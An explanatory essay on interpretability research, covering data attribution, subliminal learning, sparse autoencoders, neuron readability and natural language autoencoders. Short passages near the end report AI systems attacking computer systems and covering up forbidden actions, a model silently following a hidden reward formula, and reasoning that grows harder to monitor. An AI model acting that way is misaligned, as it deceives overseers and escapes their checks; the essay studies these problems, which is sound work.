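TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its accuracy was still modest, with an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10 using 100 networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the error to treating the network as linear, and finds that compressing the gradients too much can add more. It also concludes that this linear approximation still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The paper's proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, which is not true of many deep networks.

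In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) improved greatly on these results by calculating the influence function exactly. Their method follows the effect of each example's weight through every step of training. They also narrow the question to one particular network by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, which removes the effect of chance. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model they trained further on examples of instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

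MAGIC needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified to meet this condition. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one MAGIC calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but only on a single query. The tests also removed random examples, but someone investigating an assumption would want to remove a chosen group, such as every patient with asthma.

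### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. In larger models, the connection between the query and the most influential training texts was more abstract and depended less on shared wording. But a text's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query and its completion. For example, a text that names Warsaw and then describes it as Poland's capital might have almost no influence on a model completing "The capital of Poland is".

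These observations came from reading the highest-scoring texts, but reading them cannot show whether the model would have behaved differently without them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

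In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the examples with the highest scores contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain kind of grammar. One kind involved words like "anymore", which normally need a negative such as "not". The largest model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs when trained with such sentences and in 54% when trained without them. Guessing would give 50%. The model trained with these sentences had clearly learned from them, so a good attribution method should give them high scores.

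The best method worked well for sentences like "There are few cars", which made up as much as 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples. The share was at most 51% for words like "anymore" and only 30% for words like "himself". BM25, a standard search method that matches words without using the model, scored 100% for "himself". Many of the other high-scoring examples were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

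Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger's team removed the Wikipedia sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that named only one. Of roughly 660 facts that the original model had learned, the new model lost 261. It may have guessed some of the rest from related facts, and the filter probably missed some sentences. For the facts it lost, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both parts, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

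In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by training Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when only one document taught each fact, but when 50 differently worded documents did, it placed fewer than 10% of them in its top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%, while BM25 did well in both tests.

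Low scores are partly a correct answer to the counterfactual question of what deleting one document would change. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one changes almost nothing, even though deleting all 50 would stop the model from learning it. But the 50 should still rank above unrelated documents, and Yu and colleagues found two reasons why they often don't. The first is that methods average over all the words in a document, although only a few state the fact. The second is that, with the usual loss, a word's gradient contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the word. A word predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact.

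Yu's team removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Removing the factor also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, as measured by how much the model changed when it was retrained without the selected documents.

Retraining the model without the selected documents is the more relevant test, because the documents that state a fact are not always the ones that taught it. On the same older benchmark, Park's team had found that TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding documents labelled as stating a fact. Yet removing the documents selected by TRAK and retraining reduced the model's accuracy on those facts more than removing the labelled documents did.

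The most accurate of these results come from models with at most a few billion parameters, usually after brief further training on a small dataset. It is still unclear whether similar methods could trace what a much larger model learned from its original training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

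### Is a ranked list an account of an assumption?

Suppose a perfect method listed the ten patients whose training records did most to lower the asthmatic woman's predicted risk. All ten might have had asthma and survived, but they might also all have been under 50 with a normal temperature. A doctor would have to guess which shared property mattered. The list would be evidence about the model's assumption, but it would not include the claim that asthma lowers the risk of death.

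It is easy to guess wrong about which training examples influenced a model's output. Park's team used TRAK on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to study a picture of giraffes whose caption did not mention giraffes. The most similar training images all showed giraffes. The images that TRAK scored as most influential had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals", and some showed other animals.

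A more precise question can narrow the choice. Sindlinger and colleagues asked which examples favoured a correct sentence over an almost identical incorrect one. This comparison was essential for words like "anymore" and "himself", because examples that favoured the correct sentence considered on its own often had nothing to do with the grammar being tested. Similarly, a doctor could ask which patients made the network predict a lower risk for this woman than for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. But the doctor must already suspect the asthma entry to ask this.

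Datamodels can reveal groups of images that nobody has named. Each test image has a list of weights, one for every training image, and test images with similar lists depend on similar training data. Ilyas and colleagues grouped images this way and then tested the groups by changing the training data. People still have to work out what the members of a group have in common, though other methods can supply part of the interpretation. In one case, sentences translated from a model's activations helped researchers trace a language-switching fault to its training data.

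*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive value to developers lies in explanation. The examples that have most influenced a model so far are not necessarily the ones it should learn from next, so developers need to find out why those examples mattered.

### Traits that no reader could find in the data

Reading the influential examples may reveal nothing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that did not consist of numbers in the required format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When the teacher loved owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the student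 answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on data that looked like "845, 778, 982".

Cloud's team did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, or when the student only read the numbers in its prompt without training on them. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's original parameters fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains customers' models, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

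The researchers could still trace the trait to the data as a whole, because students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did not acquire it. But even if an attribution method correctly identified the most influential sequences, a reader would see only numbers. Studying them more carefully would probably not help, because the effect depends on a shared base model, which suggests that the numbers transfer the trait only to a model with similar parameters.

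### What documentation can add

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a written account of why and how it was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. If the account for the number sequences included the name of the model that produced them and its prompt, a developer would have good reason to check the student for a preference for owls.

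Documentation can also record facts that are missing from the examples. For the pneumonia data, it could include what a zero means and how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. For the COVID-19 X-rays, it could list the sources of the positive and negative images. Each of these facts suggests an assumption that a model might learn and a way to test for it.

Documentation cannot show whether a particular model has learned the assumption, and it can only include what its writers know. The researchers on the original pneumonia project could not have warned about the chest-pain pattern, because they had not noticed it.

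## Can a network's internal parts be labelled with human concepts?

To find out whether a model has learned a particular assumption, researchers can also study its internal parts, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes this as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out what each one does and how they interact. An obvious component is the neuron, a unit that produces a single activation. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label the neurons and then read off which concepts were active for any input.

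### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Many neurons do not fit a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, in Google's early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that language models also contain polysemantic neurons, alongside others with a single clear meaning.

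The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts:

$$\text{cat} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{boat} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

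To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the results. For a photograph of a cat, the checks give 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and boat. If the network treats negative results as zero, it correctly detects only the cat. A cat and a car together produce activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for cat and car each give 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. But if all three appear, their activations cancel out and the network detects nothing.

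The scheme therefore works only when the concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on data of this kind and found that they stored more concepts than they had neurons. Such neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, since a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, as the first neuron in the example does to cats, cars and boats. Superposition thus predicts polysemantic neurons, and many researchers took them as evidence for it.

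Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways neurons can become polysemantic. In one, the network has enough neurons for all its concepts, but the concepts' directions don't line up with the neurons. If the direction for cat is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for car is (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the dot product with the car direction is zero when the picture shows only a cat.

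### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the concepts beforehand. De Santis's group did this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, record the activations $a$ of one layer, and train the autoencoder to compute

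$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most directions can be absent. $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions are all parameters of the autoencoder, and $\hat a$ is its reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

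The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises long sums, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually call the directions "features", though earlier sections used that word for parts of the input.

Anthropic tried this in a 2023 study of a single-layer language model with 512 neurons. A rater scored how readable each part was on a scale from 0 to 14. The median direction scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it did.

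The loss is lower for short sums, whether or not the network uses the directions in them. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could represent a picture of a cat and a car as one unit of cat plus one unit of car, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If such pictures were common, it could halve the penalty by learning a separate direction, (0.5, 0.87), for the pair. A researcher would then find a "cat with car" concept that the network stores only as two separate concepts. The value of $\lambda$ and the number of directions therefore affect which concepts the researcher finds.

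The reconstruction also loses information. In a comment in Bushnaq (2024), *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that when the output of the best autoencoders of the time replaced the real activations of one layer, the language model usually performed no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out gets no label, and the model may rely on some of it.

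### From a direction to a label, and a test of the label

A direction is only a list of numbers, so naming it takes further work:

1. Researchers collect the texts in which the direction is most strongly present.
2. A person or a language model reads them and proposes a label.
3. Another language model receives the label and some new texts, and predicts where the direction will be present. Its accuracy is the label's automated interpretability score.
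4. Researchers strengthen or remove the direction inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the label implies.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reported a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it in several languages. When the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

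A label based on the strongest examples may be too narrow. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a direction that researchers took to mean "God" might appear in any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or in text with no logical connection to God. The fourth step tests what the direction does instead of when it appears. But at ten times its normal maximum, a direction may have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

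### Tracing one answer through the model

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which labelled directions contributed to which others and to the output. A list of labelled directions doesn't show these connections. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

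To draw one, the team first replaced the model's neurons with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which predicts what a layer will send out from what it receives. They also held fixed the attention pattern, which determines how the model moves information between words. With those two changes, the contribution of direction $s$ to a later direction $t$ is a simple product:

$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = f_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

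where $f_s$ is how strongly $s$ is present and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an unlabelled error.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph for this prompt includes a group of directions that they labelled "Texas". Directions for Dallas and for states contribute to this group, which combines with directions for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas directions with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, even though it never wrote the word "Texas".

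Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even those graphs captured only a small part of the computation. The graphs also leave out the attention pattern, so they can show what information the model took from the word "Dallas" but not why it attended to that word.

### Good scores without a trained model

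An untrained network is a useful check on any of these labels, for the same reasons as with heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised in January 2026), they report that in many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models, and that the reconstructions were often about as accurate.

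Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find directions that correspond to single words, and a label such as "the word *river*" easily scores well. Similarly, a pneumonia network with random parameters would respond to the asthma entry in its input. A researcher could correctly label the resulting direction "asthma", although the network had learned nothing about asthma. Heap's team concludes that high average scores do not guarantee that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and recommends routinely comparing them with scores from random networks. The team also wants measures of how abstract the labelled concepts are.

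Repeating the training can also produce a different set of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only about 30% of their directions. Some of the others may still describe the model correctly, since each run could have found part of a larger collection. But a researcher who trains one autoencoder cannot conclude that the model lacks a concept because the autoencoder did not find it.

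On practical tasks, simpler methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders or better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect a concept in a model's activations and ways to steer the model towards it, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. One of the best detectors was the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, which takes a few lines of code to compute. For steering, an ordinary written instruction worked best.

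However, the simpler methods need someone to name the concept first, while an autoencoder produces its own list. This advantage could matter a great deal to someone looking for unexpected assumptions, but tests on concepts researchers already chose do not measure it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even correct labels may fit together in more than one way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which preceded their dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical tasks such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for circuits that reproduced the networks' answers. They found many such circuits for the same network, and a single circuit could also have several interpretations.

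The following invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, and four units:

| Unit | Active when |
|---|---|
| 1 | A or B is true, or both |
| 2 | Both are true |
| 3 | Only A is true |
| 4 | Only B is true |

The network subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, adds units 3 and 4, and halves the total. It outputs "true" if the result is above 0.25. Suppose a researcher keeps only units 1 and 2. The result is 0.5 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise, so this circuit gets all four cases right. She concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". A colleague keeps only units 3 and 4, which also get every case right, and concludes that the network checks for "A alone or B alone". The full network uses both circuits, but each explanation leaves one out.

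An exhaustive search like the one by Méloux's team is possible only in very small networks. In a large language model, a researcher who finds one circuit that reproduces a behaviour usually can't tell how many others also reproduce it.

### Were neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped publish the original cat-and-car example, and he now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that people can read neural networks, but that doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

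Cammarata thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects the V shapes they share. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face.

His general explanation for polysemantic neurons is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from its original concept to related ones, and from those to others. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of concepts looks arbitrary, although each step made sense. Under superposition, by contrast, a network can put any two concepts in the same neuron if they seldom occur together.

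The two explanations make different predictions about networks with few neurons. If superposition is right, neurons in smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the original network. After changing the architecture but keeping the same size and training data, he judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is better evidence than a new reading of one neuron, though it still depends on his judgement of what counts as a single concept. It also suggests that the original network's neurons were hard to read because of faults in that network, but the original remains just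 as hard to explain.

#### The estimate of 90%

Cammarata's most quoted figure concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In models of this kind, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron may do a different job at each of these two ends, called poles. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

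Counting poles instead of neurons probably makes the result look better. A neuron that detected shipwrecks when positive and legal contracts when negative would count as two poles that each detect one concept, although many people would call the neuron polysemantic.

The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor considers. When a neuron for the *Titanic* is only weakly active, the text may be about other voyages or the steam engines of the period, and auditors might disagree about whether this is one topic or three. Cammarata discusses these difficulties and included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one. In sets he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes the samples as relatively small.

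Many readers compared the 90% with the result of a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that these figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison using GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. This comparison uses the same model, but both the tools and the criterion have changed. The earlier project scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, which is a stricter test than whether the neuron has one main meaning.

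#### Testing the descriptions

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each word. All its authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these neurons each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of its performance seems to depend on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But Bushnaq had warned that a small increase in loss can represent a large decline in a capable model. Switching off weak activations could also disrupt a rare behaviour without raising the average loss much.

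The team then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also compared neurons with random directions, an appropriate control because random combinations of neurons should be harder to describe if individual neurons are special.

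Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested these in three ways:

- A language model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation for each word. When these predictions replaced the real activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.
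- A language model wrote new text to fit the description. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% less impressive. The description "mentions the *Titanic*" would separate a passage about the *Titanic* from a recipe even if the neuron responded to every kind of ship. The 73% is better evidence, since the predictions had to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Heap's objection would still stand unless the descriptions did much worse on an untrained copy of the model.

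#### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier studies labelled a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, which is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

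In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They counted single occasions on which a neuron was active, so this does not mean that 99% of neurons have one job. The "John" neuron, for example, passes their test even though two very different topics activate it. Cammarata's estimate concerns the jobs a pole has across all inputs. The two results therefore support each other only in a general way, by suggesting that neurons are less arbitrary than researchers had thought.

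The result also depends on the method. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what a neuron contributes using the J-lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model affects the words it will produce, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and propose a version of the J-lens that filters them out.

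Shone and Dunlap also tested how the model stores facts. They usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact may be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though a reader would have to find all of them.

#### The critics

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. IBTimes UK reports his view that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something dangerous when it is active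 with a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from either label.

The choice of texts could matter as much as the definition. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web pages might behave differently on gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns the model must learn from the prompt. People most need explanations of the model's behaviour on these unusual inputs. The contributor also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

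Older evidence also suggests that neurons are not always the best parts to label. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. Cammarata might attribute this to AlexNet's architecture, as he does for InceptionV1, but the case for neurons would then have to be made separately for each type of network.

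### From labels to assumptions

Even if researchers can label every neuron in the pneumonia network, a neuron correctly labelled "patient has asthma" would give a doctor only a concept, not one of the propositions that Chalmers wants.

The connections between a network's parts provide some of the missing information. If an attribution graph showed that the asthma neuron lowered one patient's predicted risk of death, it would support a claim only about that patient's prediction. Researchers would have to check many other patients before concluding that the network assumes asthma is protective, because the effect might reverse for older people or those with a fever.

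Even then, a person has to interpret the connection. The graph for the Dallas prompt shows that directions for Dallas strengthen directions for Texas, which people naturally read as "Dallas is in Texas" but which could mean only that the two names often occur together. The California experiment narrows the possibilities by showing that the model uses whichever state is present to find a capital. Likewise, researchers discovered the faulty assumption about nested lists in OpenAI's sparse language model by working out that a circuit took an average, since no label for any single part of the circuit contained that assumption.

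Cammarata expects this kind of work to become easier as more parts are labelled, because explaining one part limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network might be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception. The idea that this could be most of what interpretability needs is, he says, highly speculative.

The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Because the neurons needed no extra training, they could be useful where nobody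 has collected examples of the behaviour.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team did much of the work on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, with the long-term aim of understanding models completely by breaking them into readable components. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that this was no longer the team's main focus. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail.

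Developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers need tools that can monitor those activations while the model is in use.

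Another reason is the need to investigate past misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause of such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. They can often make progress without labelling the rest of the network.

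Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress directly. Both teams chose narrower questions, which may not require a label for every part, but neither decision shows that a full decomposition is impossible. Some newer tools use a separate model to describe activations in whole sentences rather than label each part.

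## Can a network's internal states be translated into sentences?

Unlike a list of labels such as "Dallas" and "Texas", a sentence can express a proposition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that turns a language model's activations into short English passages. Users do not have to name a concept or ask a question first, so the method could in principle reveal an assumption that nobody suspected.

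### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that text takes the place of the learned directions. It consists of two altered copies of the language model under study, a verbalizer that turns activations into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into activations. Training repeats four steps:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record $h$, the list of activations in one layer at one word. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
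2. They insert $h$ into a prompt for the verbalizer, at a point where a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor receives only this description and produces its own list of activations, $\hat h$.
4. The researchers adjust both copies to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns from the size and direction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error.

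Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a post for general readers, explains that the procedure is roundabout because nobody knows what the activations encode, so researchers cannot check a description directly. Instead, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This process cannot start from unaltered copies of the model, because a verbalizer that has never received activations in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a text. A later penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The summaries and the penalty make the descriptions readable,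 but the researchers acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

The team measures reconstruction by the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over many texts. Always guessing this average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end for the three Claude models in the study.

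### Why a false sentence can score well

Suppose a language model reads the record of an asthmatic woman and rates her risk of death as low. Two possible descriptions of its activations are "She has asthma, and the model rates her risk as low because of it" and "She has asthma, and the model rates her risk as low in spite of it". At most one is true, but a reconstructor could produce almost the same activations from either, because both mention asthma and a low risk. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues, a description can score well by identifying the activations even if it misdescribes what they do in the model.

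Because the two copies are trained together, even a consistent error could survive training. If the verbalizer always wrote "in spite of" when "because of" was correct, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the mistake. Fraser-Taliente's team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But paraphrasing a false sentence preserves its false meaning, so this test would not catch the error.

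Training may still favour the truth to some extent. The researchers deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, though both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activations, and that true claims do better because they are usually closer. The experiment did not cover claims about how the model processes its input, the kind that would state a learned assumption.

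Researchers can use the reconstructor to test such claims by intervention. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

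This shows that the activations influence the choice. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might encode a belief about rewards, the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, any of which would respond to the change in the same way. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### How informative and accurate the descriptions are

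Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The team expects that a language model given the full input text would do well on all five tests, so the results are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that these tasks require one.

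The descriptions also made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The team therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the advantage of sentences over labels, since a sentence can make a specific claim like "asthma lowers the risk" instead of only naming the themes "asthma" and "low risk".

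*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) later found better evidence that the descriptions add something. It tested how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could judge a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of its activations at a few random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The activations apparently contained information missing from the model's answers when it read the text, although the verbalizer may have inferred some of it. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so this test leaves less for an NLA to reveal in a more capable model.

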